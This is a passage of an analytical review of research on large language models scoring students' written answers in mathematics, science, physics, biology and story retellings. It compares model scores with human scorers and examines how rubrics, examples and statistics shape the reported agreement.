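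Published samples may also be easier to score than ordinary answers. They are meant to show what each score looks like, and a borderline answer would do that poorly. Massachusetts DESE describes the anchor answers used to train scorers as typical and "solid", though the published samples may not be the same answers.

This affects which human figure to compare the models with. During scoring in 2023, the state mixed in answers that experts had already scored. In grades 3 to 8 mathematics, scorers matched the experts' score on 91 to 95 percent of these answers, more often than two scorers matched each other on ordinary answers. The official scores of published samples are probably more like the experts' scores than one scorer's judgment. By that standard, GPT-5's 83.9 percent is somewhat below human accuracy.

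The choice of answers can't explain the low exact agreement in science. If every score had been equally common in 2023, two human scorers would still have agreed on about 70 percent of science answers, but no model reached 60 percent.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

If the team took the bundle's example answers from the same PDFs, a model might have had to score an answer that was already in its prompt with the correct score attached. The study doesn't report where the examples came from or whether the team kept them separate from the answers being scored. In mathematics, testing the models on one answer per score would leave only a spare top-scoring answer from each published set, which couldn't illustrate the lower scores. In English, it would leave almost nothing.

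The team could have found separate examples for at least some questions, because Massachusetts DESE's *Sample Constructed-Response Item Training Pack* (2024) has one set of scored anchor answers and another set of unscored practice answers. The results also make widespread overlap seem unlikely. A model that found the same answer in its prompt could copy the score, and would match far more than 26 to 58 percent of the scores in science and English. A smaller overlap could still have raised the mathematics figures.

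The answers could also have been in the models' training data. The 2021 samples had been online since August of that year, about four years before GPT-5 came out. However, the students' answers in the PDFs appear to be images, which are harder to use for training than ordinary web text. The 2025 samples went online that summer, after the release of Claude Sonnet 4. Comparing the models' agreement with human scorers on the 2021 and 2025 answers would have been a simple check, but the study doesn't report results by year. The 2026 samples, which went online that July, are newer than all four models and would make a cleaner test.

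### Missing scores

The models did not score many of the answers. GPT-5 scored 273 of the 332 mathematics answers, 158 of the 262 science answers and 128 of the 228 English answers. The Claude models scored at least 96 percent of the science answers but only about half of the English ones. The study lists timeouts, length limits and output in the wrong format as typical causes, and reports that English answers were more likely to time out.

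The agreement figures leave out these failures. If long or messy answers failed more often, the remaining ones were probably easier to score. The models also scored different subsets, so the table is not a strict comparison between them. A teacher would have to score the missing answers by hand. Of all the answers, including the missing ones, GPT-5 gave the official score to 69 percent in mathematics and 35 percent in science.

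### Figures that don't fit together

The study also reports PRMSE. The team acknowledges that calculating it requires more than one human score, but mentions only one official score per answer and doesn't explain how it estimated human error. The mathematics values are roughly what the team would have got by using the state's correlation of about 0.95 between human scorers.

If it did this, the correction was too large, because it removed as much human error as ordinary scoring contains from scores that experts had probably checked. Without the correction, GPT-5's PRMSE in mathematics would fall from 0.95 to about 0.90, and Claude Sonnet 4's for essay ideas from 0.94 to about 0.8. Both would still be good, but the essay figure would no longer be close to perfect.

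The discussion section gives a QWK of 0.834 for mathematics, which matches none of the four models in the results table. It pairs this with GPT-5's PRMSE of 0.946, but the table gives GPT-5 a QWK of 0.951. The table is more believable because its mathematics results for GPT-5, including exact agreement and average error, are consistent with one another. The 0.834 may be left over from an earlier draft. The discussion also seems to swap the shares of scores within one point, giving 94.3 percent for mathematics and 98.0 percent for science.

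The results for conventions, which Massachusetts scores from 0 to 3, have a more serious problem. If all the scores were whole numbers on that scale, GPT-5's exact agreement and average error of 1.02 points would limit its root-mean-square error (which gives large errors extra weight) to 1.42, but the study reports 1.49. The figures for GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are impossible for the same reason. The models may have scored some essays on the wrong scale. That would lower QWK however well they judged the writing, so the QWK range of 0.39 to 0.78 is weak evidence of how well these models can assess conventions.

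The study describes the official scores as purely human, but some may not be. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education now has a computer give the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8, and people check 10 percent of them. People presumably reviewed the essays that the state chose to publish.

### The company behind the grader

Eight of the study's nine authors appear on the team page of Colleague AI, a company that makes AI tools for teachers. Two of them, Min Sun and Kevin He, co-founded the company. According to Colleague AI's account of its history, it began as a research project at the University of Washington and became independent in 2024 under a firm called Hensun Innovation. Kevin He is the firm's chief executive. Sun also directs a university research centre with a $10 million federal grant, whose work includes further developing the company's assistant,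 according to the University of Washington College of Education's *Interdisciplinary, cross-sector team led by UW's Dr. Min Sun awarded $10 million*.

The team therefore has a financial and professional interest in showing that this kind of grader works. But it reports unfavorable results, including the missing scores and the failures in English, and advises against using the models alone for final grades. Independent researchers could repeat most of the work if the team published its prompts and a list of the answers.

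### What the study supports

In mathematics, GPT-5 came within one point of the official score on 271 of 273 answers with no training on the questions. A poor scorer could not easily do that, even if the scores were evenly spread or the answers were clear. The result is much better than those of the older prompted models on the ASAP benchmark, but that benchmark has no mathematics questions.

In science, the models could sort answers roughly by quality but chose the exact score less reliably than trained people do. In English, the evidence shows little except that results vary greatly between models. The study had about five answers per question, which is too few to tell whether a model fails badly on particular questions, as GPT-4.1 did on the ASAP question about Rose.

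The team recommends using the models for feedback and practice while teachers keep control of official grades. Teachers in an earlier pilot seem to have reached a similar view, valuing the comments but distrusting the scores (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*).

### A larger test with newer models

*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) avoided several of these problems. It used 32,534 answers to mock versions of GCSEs, the exams that students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners had independently marked every answer, so the study could compare models and people on the same answers. About 15 percent of the answers included handwriting or drawings, which the models had to read from an image.

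The prompt was much simpler than the Massachusetts bundle. It contained the question, the mark scheme, the student's answer and a one-line instruction, with no scored examples. The team set each model to do as little reasoning as possible before answering. For each subject, the table shows the best model's QWK, averaged across the examiners.

| Subject | Two examiners | Best model |
|---|---|---|
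| English | 0.65 | 0.75 (GPT-5.5) |
| Mathematics | 0.84 | 0.86 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Sciences | 0.69 | 0.74 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The team calculated QWK separately for each question and then averaged the results, giving more weight to questions worth more marks, so differences in difficulty between questions could not inflate the figures. The answers covered the full range of attainment, which probably raised QWK for examiners and models alike.

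These results are much stronger evidence than the Massachusetts ones that general-purpose models can match human scorers. The lead in mathematics is tiny, with a 95 percent interval that starts at zero, but the leads in English and science are clearer. Choosing the best model after seeing the results slightly overstates how well the models did. In mathematics and science, most of the other models also agreed with examiners about as well as a second examiner would. Small models often did as well as large ones.

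The results for English are again the least certain. There are only eight questions and 899 answers, and the examiners agreed with each other so poorly that their level of agreement was easy for the models to match. In the one essay question that Fox and colleagues print in full, a single mark out of 40 covers both content and technical accuracy. A combined mark like this can't show whether newer models have improved at scoring conventions.

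This study's three authors also have a commercial interest, since they all work for Medly AI, which owns the mock exams. They conclude that current models are reliable enough to act as a second marker. The company has released part of the dataset, so outsiders can check some of the results, but future models may also train on those answers.

The benchmarking company Vals AI has tested even newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on student submissions. Its test measures whether a model applies each rubric item correctly, so the results can't be compared with QWK scores. The first version counted a submission as correctly graded only if the model got every item right, and a grader that never deducted a point would have scored 42 percent.

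## Physics and biology answers that are partly correct

In Massachusetts, GPT-5 could tell weak science answers from strong ones but often missed the exact score. Scorers have little reason to disagree about an answer that is entirely right or entirely wrong. With a partly correct answer, they have to decide how much the correct part is worth. If many answers on a test are excellent or very poor, overall agreement can be high even when scorers often disagree on the rest.

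### Accurate totals, inexact partial credit

In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 520 handwritten exam papers from India. The papers came from two stages of the selection for the country's Physics Olympiad team and from a university course in quantum mechanics. The model scored everything twice using the official rubrics. For the second round, the researchers clarified the rubrics for three questions and told the model to work page by page and note where it found the evidence for each mark.

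GPT-5.5's total scores correlated with the official ones at 0.91 to 0.97 in the first round and 0.93 to 0.96 in the second. In both rounds, the five students it scored highest in the final selection were also the examiners' top five. It was less accurate on the 7,058 scores for individual parts of questions, matching the official score on 63 percent in the first round and 70 percent in the second. Where the examiners had given partial credit, it matched their score on only 24.6 percent of parts in the first round and 32.8 percent in the second.

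Some of this weakness comes from the number of possible scores. Scores usually went up in half marks, so a part worth 3 marks had five possible partial scores but only one full score. In the second round, the model still gave partial credit to 86 percent of the partly correct parts. When both the model and the examiners gave partial credit, their scores differed by 0.72 marks on average. No second examiner scored the papers independently, so the study can't show whether two examiners would have agreed more closely.

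### Four instructors and GPT-4o

*Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026) did compare human scorers with each other, but on a much smaller scale. The study used 20 handwritten answers to one three-part exam question from a first-year university physics course. Students had to work out how long a stone thrown from a library roof takes to land, its velocity on landing, and whether it lands in a pool. Four experienced instructors wrote the rubrics together, practised on other answers and then scored independently. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored images of the same pages.

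In the first round, everyone scored ten answers on six skills, each from 0 to 3, so each answer could receive up to 18 points. For each skill, scorers read the whole answer and chose a general description, such as "Mastery" or "Growing". The first two rows of the table give the intraclass correlations (ICCs) that Tang and colleagues report. The other rows are calculated from the individual scores, which they publish in full.

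| | All 10 answers | 7 very strong or weak answers | 3 middling answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC, four people | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| ICC, four people and GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Average gap between two people, in points | 1.97 | 1.74 | 2.50 |
| Average gap between GPT-4o and a person, in points | 1.70 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Standard deviation of the answers' average human scores | 4.90 | 5.94 | 1.42 |

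Adding GPT-4o to the four human scorers barely changed the ICCs, but this is a weak test of the model because six of the ten pairs of scorers are still two people. The gaps in points between scorers are more informative. GPT-4o's scores were closer to a typical person's than another person's were on the very strong and weak answers, and slightly further away on the middling ones. It gave full marks to one middling answer that the instructors had scored 16, 16, 14 and 11.

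### Where the 0.28 comes from

The instructors' ICC of 0.28 on the three middling answers may overstate their disagreement, because ICC also falls when answers have similar scores. These three had average human scores of 11.5, 13.5 and 14.25, while the other seven ranged from 4.75 to 18.

The published scores make it possible to separate the two effects.

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance from disagreement)

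- Middling answers: 1.67 / (1.67 + 4.31) = 0.28
- Other answers: 34.5 / (34.5 + 2.85) = 0.92

Most of the drop in ICC, from 0.92 for the very strong and weak answers to 0.28 for the middling ones, comes from the narrow range of the middling answers' scores. The instructors did find the middling answers harder to score consistently, and the variance from disagreement was about 50 percent higher for them. But if the instructors had disagreed as little about the middling answers as they did about the others, the ICC for the middling answers would have risen only to 0.37. If they had disagreed as much about the very strong and weak answers as they did about the middling ones, the ICC for the very strong and weak answers would still have been 0.89.

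The extra disagreement was mainly about generosity. On the three middling answers, one instructor averaged 14.7 points and another 10.7. On the other seven, the same two averaged 13.7 and 13.1. They seem to have had similar standards for very good and very bad work but disagreed about how much credit incomplete work deserves. With only three middling answers, this could easily be chance. The data also contain at least one error, a score of 20 on the 18-point scale.

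### A checklist and ten new answers

For the second round, the instructors replaced the general descriptions with a checklist worth 20 points. For example, a student could earn one point for finding the vertical component of the stone's velocity and another for correctly solving the quadratic equation. The human ICC rose to 0.94 overall, and from 0.28 to 0.89 for middling answers. Pathak and colleagues cite the latter rise as evidence that explicit conditions for each mark help human scorers too.

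The checklist may well have helped, but by much less than the rise in ICC suggests. The second round used a different set of ten answers, none of which had an average human score between 7 and 14. Tang and colleagues don't list the answers they classed as middling, but for that group to have an ICC of 0.89, it must have combined an answer that scored 6 or 7 with others that scored at least 14. Its scores were therefore much more spread out than those of the first round's middling group, which alone would have raised the ICC.

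The scorers' disagreement in points changed less. Excluding answers that all four people gave full marks, the standard deviation of the four scores averaged 1.83 points out of 18 in the first round and 1.48 out of 20 in the second. Student 17's answer, which Tang and colleagues give as an example of middling work, had a standard deviation of 2.38 points, as high as for any middling answer in the first round.

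GPT-4o scored the second set under eight settings, four times each. When it received only the checklist, adding its scores gave an ICC of 0.90 to 0.92 overall and 0.77 to 0.90 for middling answers. Changing the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, had little consistent effect. Adding one scored example to the prompt had a large, mostly harmful effect. The ICC for middling answers fell to between −0.09 and 0.14, although at one temperature the overall ICC was still 0.92.

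The table shows average scores, out of 20, for the three answers that the example affected most.

| Student | Four people | GPT-4o, no example | GPT-4o, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 14.5 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| 18 | 18.0 | 19.9 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 14.3 |

Tang and colleagues think the example, an answer that had earned full marks, led the model to require complete correctness and give too little partial credit. That would explain the lower scores for students 17 and 18, but not why student 20's score nearly doubled. Student 20's scores also varied widely across the four runs, with standard deviations of about 6 to 7 points, so a fault in the set-up is possible.

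### Biology answers at every level of quality

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* gives better evidence because it uses more answers and counts disagreements directly. A team led by Abigail Gurin Schleifer tested scorers on 304 answers in Hebrew from 152 high-school students. One question asked how carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke makes exercise difficult, and the other asked the same about anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells. The rubric lists ten ideas, such as cells receiving less oxygen, and an answer earns one point for each idea it includes.

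The biology education expert who wrote the rubric scored every answer, and the team treated those scores as correct. It compared them with scores from a second expert, a fine-tuned encoder and three prompted models. The encoder was trained on 669 scored answers to each question. The prompted models received ten examples for each idea, five that earned the point and five that didn't. They judged each idea three times, and the team used the majority judgment.

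The table shows how many of the ten ideas each scorer judged differently from the first expert. The figures are averages of the published results for each score level and, except for Claude, for both questions.

| First expert's score | Second expert | Fine-tuned encoder | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5, smoking | Claude Opus 4.5, anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
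| 2–3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| 4–7 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 8–9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

Both GPT models were nearly perfect on complete answers and good on the weakest ones, but they misjudged about a quarter of the ideas in answers that scored 4 to 7. Unlike a low ICC, this error rate can't result from a narrow range of scores. Counting misjudged ideas does make middle-scoring answers look somewhat harder, because a scorer that knew an answer's total but guessed which ideas had earned the points would make no mistakes at a score of 0 or 10 and about five at a score of 5. But the second expert differed from the first on an average of only 0.3 ideas per answer in the middle range, so partly correct answers need not cause much disagreement.

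The two experts probably agreed more closely than two ordinary teachers would, because the second expert had used the same rubric in an earlier study and reviewed it with the first expert before scoring. Some score levels seem to include ten or fewer answers per question, so small differences between neighbouring levels are unreliable.

Task-specific training cut disagreement in the middle range by about half, from 2.5 ideas with GPT-5.2 to 1.2 with the encoder, but this was still about four times the second expert's figure. The encoder was worse than both GPT models on complete answers. Adding examples to the prompt reduced the number of ideas GPT-4o misjudged in the middle range from 3.1 with two examples to 2.6 with four, but only to 2.4 with ten.

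The results for Claude Opus 4.5 make it harder to attribute the encoder's results to fine-tuning alone. On the smoking question, Claude's 1.4 in the middle range was close to the encoder's 1.2, although Claude had no training on the task. On the anaemia question, it credited answers that contained none of the ideas with more than half of them. The prompts came from earlier work with GPT-4o and may have suited Claude badly on that question.

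### One answer through the rubric

*Transformer-based Hebrew NLP models for Short Answer Scoring in Biology* (Gurin Schleifer, Beigman Klebanov and colleagues, 2023) includes an answer to the smoking question that shows why partly correct answers are difficult to score. The student explains that carbon monoxide binds to haemoglobin in red blood cells, so "less oxygen binds to hemoglobin, which affects the rate of cellular respiration". The student adds that respiration slows down and the cells generate less energy, leaving too little for physical activity.

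This earlier version of the rubric has 11 ideas for the question.

| Idea | In the student's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Less oxygen binds to haemoglobin | Stated | 1 |
| Haemoglobin or red blood cells carry oxygen | Implied | 0 |
| The body has less oxygen | Implied | 0 |
| The cells have less oxygen | Implied | 0 |
| Respiration uses oxygen | Implied | 0 |
| Respiration produces energy | Implied | 0 |
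| Respiration slows down | Stated | 1 |
| The term "cellular respiration" | Used | 1 |
| There is less energy | Stated | 1 |
| The term "energy" or "ATP" | Used | 1 |
| Exercise uses energy | Implied | 1 |

The answer scored 6 out of 11. Nothing in it is wrong, and it lost all five points for not stating steps that the student's argument needs. Less oxygen on haemoglobin could slow respiration only if the blood carries oxygen to the cells and respiration uses it. A scorer who assumed that the student knew this would give the answer 11.

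The hardest decision is whether the student has said that respiration produces energy. The student wrote that cells generate less energy because respiration slows, which is very close to that idea, but received no point for it. The student did receive the point for the idea that exercise uses energy, despite writing only that the cells lack enough energy for exercise. The experts may have had good reasons for treating the two differently, but a model would have difficulty inferring them from the short definitions in the rubric. The instruction in the 2026 study's sample prompt to give a point if the idea is "present in the response" doesn't make clear whether an implied idea counts. The ten examples might clarify this if they include a similar case.

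### Whether a scorer may assume a missing step

The biology rubric is meant to test whether students can explain a chain of causes step by step, so it makes sense to withhold credit for missing steps. An examiner who mainly wants to know whether a student can solve a problem might overlook a skipped line. Both approaches are reasonable, but two scorers who take different ones will disagree mostly about partly correct answers, because complete answers leave little to assume and very poor ones give scorers little reason to assume the student knew what was missing.

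Researchers disagree about whether models infer more from students' answers than human scorers do. In the University of Georgia's *AI may speed up the grading process for teachers* (2025), the education researcher Xiaoming Zhai describes models as "over-inferring". For example, if a student mentions a rise in temperature, a model may infer that the student knows the particles are moving faster, even though a teacher couldn't tell this from the answer.

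The example is plausible, but the study behind it did not measure how often this happens. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral, an older open model, to write scoring rules for 12 middle-school science questions and compared them with rules written by people. Mixtral's scores matched human scores on 35 percent of answers when it had no rules, 50 percent when it used the human rules, and 55 percent when it used rules it had written with the help of a general human rubric. The experiment therefore shows that rules help, but not that Mixtral needs ones written by people.

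*Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024) suggests nearly the opposite, also for physics. It argues that people try to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer, while models mostly judge how close the wording is to the rubric. If so, a model could miss a step that a person would fill in. Listing acceptable ways to express each idea improved the model's agreement with people, but the paper offers its account as only one possible explanation for that improvement.

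These findings can both be right if the human scorers followed different conventions. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) compared two scoring conventions by having six recent model configurations score answers to seven questions from about 28 university students. A strict prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification, while a lenient one gave credit for valid ideas even if imperfectly expressed. Every model's average error per question was 15 to 24 percent lower with the lenient prompt, so the human scorers had probably been fairly lenient too.

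The lenient prompt did not help the models identify which students deserved more credit. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reduced the average error in total scores from 12.7 to 8.0 points but also lowered the correlation with human totals from 0.58 to 0.34. Sapkota and Murshed added the lenient prompt after seeing that the strict one was too harsh, so its advantage might be smaller on another exam.

More specific scoring conditions can improve agreement with human scorers in ways that a general instruction to be lenient or strict can't. A quantum-mechanics question in Pathak and colleagues' study asked for a diagram of Grover's search algorithm and a mathematical description. The original rubric gave 1 point for a correct diagram and 2 for the description, and GPT-5.5 often accepted plausible-looking diagrams that lacked essential features. The team rewrote the rubric as five separate requirements,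 such as showing a rotation through a particular angle. Exact agreement rose from 15 to 45 percent, and the average error fell from 1.1 to 0.4 marks. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the team tested the new rubric on the same 40 answers that had revealed the problem.

### Sending difficult answers to people

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* proposes that models score the answers they mark as fully correct or fully incorrect and that people score the rest. This depends on the model identifying which answers are partly correct. In the second round of Pathak and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 gave zero or full marks to 14 percent of the parts that examiners had found partly correct, so under this proposal those parts would never reach a person.

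GPT-5.5's confidence was a useful but incomplete guide to how closely its scores matched the official ones. In the final Olympiad selection, it scored 1,724 of 1,898 parts with high confidence and no request for review. Of those scores, 5 percent (87 parts) differed from the official one by more than a mark, compared with roughly a third of the others. Those 87 parts still made up more than half of all the large disagreements, because the model was confident so often.

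## Story retellings: how the rubric changes agreement

Many of the physics and biology rubrics listed the steps or ideas that earned each point. With rubrics for writing and reading comprehension, the scorer often has to decide what counts as a "clear" answer or "sufficient" detail. These rubrics are subjective, because two people can understand them fully, follow them carefully and still give different scores.

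*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. An ambiguous word has several meanings, and a definition can settle which one applies. "Clear", for example, could refer to a student's handwriting or reasoning. A vague word has one meaning but a fuzzy boundary, so scorers still have to judge borderline cases even with a detailed rubric.

A mismatch between a machine and a person is therefore hard to interpret. The machine may have misread the answer, or the person may have made a mistake. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) lists fatigue, inattention and unclear instructions among the reasons a person's score may differ from their real judgment. Or both may have read the answer fairly but drawn the boundary between scores in different places. Agreement statistics don't distinguish between these cases.

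### Three rubrics for the same retellings

Henkel, Vanacore and Roberts (2025), in *When Humans Can’t Agree, Neither Can Machines*, studied a reading task with this problem. They gave each of 130 adolescents in Ghana one of two 400-word stories, and 95 of them retold the story in their own words. The task tests how well students can remember and reconstruct what they read.

Three people with master's degrees in education and classroom experience scored the retellings using rubrics with two, three and five levels. The team averaged the three scores and rounded the result to get a reference score. The table shows the individual scores for two retellings.

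| Retelling | Two levels (0–1) | Three levels (0–2) | Five levels (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lucy was a girl who like learning around..." | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 2 |
| "Lucy was different from all the other sheep..." | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 4 |

Lucy seems to be a sheep, so the first student may have misunderstood who the main character is. The student may instead have used "girl" to mean a female animal, since the retelling correctly adds that Lucy helped the shepherd, who had broken a leg. Under a rubric based on a general judgment of comprehension, it is unclear how much this matters.

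### More levels and fewer exact matches

In the first part of the study, GPT-4o scored each retelling using the story and a rubric. The table compares its scores with the reference scores. The human-human kappas are averages across pairs of scorers and appear to be quadratic weighted.

| Rubric | Kappa, two people | QWK, GPT-4o and reference | Exact agreement, GPT-4o and reference |
|---|---|---|---|
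| Two levels | 0.60 | 0.35 | 87% |
| Three levels | 0.74 | 0.78 | 85% |
| Five levels | 0.78 | 0.82 | 69% |

Henkel and colleagues conclude that the two-level rubric was inadequate and that finer rubrics help both people and models score consistently. However, GPT-4o's exact agreement fell with the finer rubric, while its QWK rose. QWK penalises near misses only lightly, and a two-level scale has no near misses.

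The published results for the three-level rubric are detailed enough to reconstruct all 88 of the scores they cover.

| | GPT-4o: 0 | GPT-4o: 1 | GPT-4o: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: 0 (bad) | 60 | 4 | 0 |
| Reference: 1 (mediocre) | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Reference: 2 (good) | 0 | 6 | 2 |

GPT-4o scored only a quarter of the good retellings as good with either rubric (4 of 16 with two levels and 2 of 8 with three). With three levels, it gave the other six the middle score of 1, so each counted as a one-point error on a longer scale.

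Combining "bad" and "mediocre" in this table would reduce kappa to 0.38, about as low as with the two-level rubric. Combining "mediocre" and "good" instead would give a kappa of 0.80. Where the boundary falls therefore seems to matter more than the number of levels. A two-level rubric that separated bad retellings from the rest might have worked well, although people and GPT-4o might have scored differently if they had used one.

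Other statistics can make fewer levels look better. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), models and people judged whether research reports written by AI met a list of criteria. Their agreement, measured by macro-F1, rose by about 20 percentage points when they used two levels instead of three. Macro-F1 gives no credit for near misses and doesn't correct for chance, so it tends to favour shorter scales.

Henkel and colleagues also report that GPT-4o came close to human reliability with the finer rubrics, but they compare its QWK with different statistics for people. For the three-level and five-level rubrics, they measure human agreement with Kendall's W, which shows how similarly several scorers rank the answers. Three people who ranked answers at random would have an average W of about 0.33, and W doesn't fall if one scorer is consistently harsher. The pairwise kappas in the table are a fairer comparison,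 and on these two rubrics GPT-4o's agreement is slightly higher than people's. That doesn't make it a better scorer than a person, because its scores are compared with the average of three people's scores.

### Retellings on which people disagreed

The second and third parts of the study used only the three-level rubric. The three people gave the same score to 62 of 94 retellings. For each of the other 32, two people gave the same score and the third differed by one point.

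For the second part, the team added Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash and ran each of the three models at three temperatures. Kappa between the models and individual human scorers was 0.66 to 0.80 on the retellings where all three scorers agreed, and 0.15 to 0.45 on the rest. Some of this drop was inevitable, because no model can match all three scorers when they disagree.

For the third part, the team compared the majority score of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash with the majority human score. The two matched on 82 percent of the retellings that all three people scored the same, with a QWK of 0.81, and on 50 percent of those they disagreed on, with a QWK of 0.52. Guessing would give a QWK of about 0, so Henkel and colleagues are too harsh when they call the 50 percent chance level. The three people matched the majority two-thirds of the time on the retellings they disagreed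 on, because one of them was always outvoted. That figure overstates their agreement, since their own scores helped to determine the majority.

Whether the three scorers agreed on a retelling is also an imperfect sign of how clear it was. If 90 percent of trained scorers would give a retelling the same score and the rest would give it the adjacent score, a panel of three would still disagree 27 percent of the time. If scorers were evenly divided between the two scores, the panel would be unanimous 25 percent of the time. In this study, two of the three people agreed fairly well even on the disputed retellings, with a kappa of 0.65, so many of the disputes may have come from the third person's more generous standard.

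Henkel and colleagues propose that models score the clear retellings and teachers score the ambiguous ones. This requires a way to tell them apart without first having three people score them all. Running a model several times would not help much, because Claude's scores at different temperatures agreed almost perfectly (0.95 to 1.0) even on the disputed retellings. The team suggests using the models' confidence to do this but did not test it. Sending every disputed retelling to a teacher would still have missed 11 of the 27 retellings on which the models' majority score differed from the human score.

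### Harsh and lenient models

Each model also had a consistent tendency to score high or low. Henkel and colleagues call these tendencies "grading personalities" and estimated them with a regression that accounts for differences in quality between retellings. Gemini gave the highest scores, Claude gave lower ones, and GPT was closest to the average. Temperature made little difference. Because of these tendencies, a student's score could depend on which model a school uses.

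The human scorers also differed in generosity, but the most generous scorer changed with the rubric. The third scorer gave the highest average score with two levels (0.37, compared with 0.17 and 0.21) and with three (0.59, compared with 0.37 and 0.36). With five levels, the first scorer was the most generous.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found similar differences on a much larger scale. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam. The average scores of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1000, although the models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

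The wording of the rubric affected which models were harshest. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese rubric, the models' order from harshest to most lenient barely changed (rank correlation 0.89). For a set of English essays, paraphrasing changed the order considerably (0.56). A model's harshness under one rubric may therefore be a poor guide to its harshness under another.

### Whether the models' explanations can be trusted

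One of the three people wrote reasons for all 94 scores, and the team judged whether each model's explanation made similar points. For example, the team counted "lacks essential narrative elements" and "missing key story components" as similar.

| Model | Explanations similar to the person's | Score matched when similar | Score matched when different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 87% | 67% |
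| GPT-4.1 | 51% | 81% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% | 69% | 77% |

Claude gave human-like explanations for 27 percent of its wrong scores, GPT-4.1 for 36 percent and Gemini for 69 percent. Henkel and colleagues state that Claude and GPT-4.1 rarely did this, and suggest that a human-like explanation from either model is a sign that the score is reliable. They cite "false positive rates" of 13 and 19 percent, but those figures are the share of human-like explanations that came with a wrong score.

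The evidence is also weak. Only Claude's difference is hard to explain by chance, and it depends on one person's reasons and a subjective judgment of similarity. A teacher would have to read the retelling and write an explanation before anyone could compare it with the model's, so the check wouldn't save the teacher any reading. The team advises against giving students the models' explanations for ambiguous work, where students most need good feedback.

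### Adding criteria and examples

The retelling rubrics differed mainly in their number of levels. Frohn, Burleigh and Chen (2025), in *Automated Scoring of Short Answer Questions with Large Language Models*, kept the scale the same and changed how much information the models received. The work took place at Khan Academy, an education non-profit, and used ten high-school algebra questions and ten English ones. For each question, the team had 20 correct and 20 incorrect answers, or 800 in total. Three people scored them all using the full rubric. Eleven models, and later four more, scored every answer under three conditions:

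- the question alone
- the question and scoring criteria
- the question, criteria and examples of correct and incorrect answers

Adding criteria made the models agree more closely with human scorers and with each other. Adding examples to the criteria did not always help. Some models scored answers to certain questions very well without criteria, probably because the question made the correct answer obvious. Models did best on questions with short, narrow answers and worse on those that allowed longer, more varied ones.

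The three people had a kappa of 0.88 on the Khan Academy answers, compared with 0.56 for the two-level retelling rubric on the same version of kappa. Both rubrics had two levels, so a two-level scale can produce good agreement. Part of the difference comes from the even split between correct and incorrect Khan Academy answers, which raises kappa. But pairs of people also gave the same score more often on the Khan Academy answers (about 94 percent) than on the retellings (84 percent), probably because it's easier to decide whether an algebra answer is correct than whether a retelling is good.

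Other experiments mostly support giving models criteria, though the benefit varies. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), a structured rubric improved every model's agreement with people on 1,200 answers. The weakest model's intraclass correlation rose from 0.79 to 0.84, still well below the 0.95 between people. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that without a rubric, scores are higher and differ more between models. But *Grade Like a Human* (2024) found that detailed rubrics improved scoring on complex questions about operating systems and worsened it on a set of simpler questions. The paper attributes this to models already knowing enough to judge simple answers.

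*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared human essay scores with those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 under different versions of the rubric. It measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is not affected by how harshly a model scores overall. On one essay question, GPT-4o's agreement with people about word choice rose from 0.44 when it scored all the criteria together without examples to 0.55 when it scored each criterion separately with examples and extra context. Separate scoring also raised Llama's agreement on word choice, to 0.55, but adding examples and context then lowered it to 0.51.

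Breaking an overall judgment into separate criteria did not reliably improve the models' agreement with people, and it may not improve people's agreement with each other either. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) cites earlier research in which people tended to agree more on overall scores than on detailed ones, because overall judgments are easier and more intuitive. This makes sense if each detailed criterion is as vague as the original, since replacing "quality" with "organisation" and "fluency" would then give scorers two vague judgments to make instead of one.

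### When a model writes the rubric

Writing a detailed rubric takes time, so people may want a model to do it. One question in the University of Georgia study asks students to explain what happens to water and dye particles when coloured sweets dissolve in cold, room-temperature and hot water. The general rubric separates answers that "fully" identify the particles and their motion from those that do so "partially". The detailed rubric written by humans replaces these words with four rules, including whether the answer identifies both kinds of particle and whether it states that particles move faster in hotter water.

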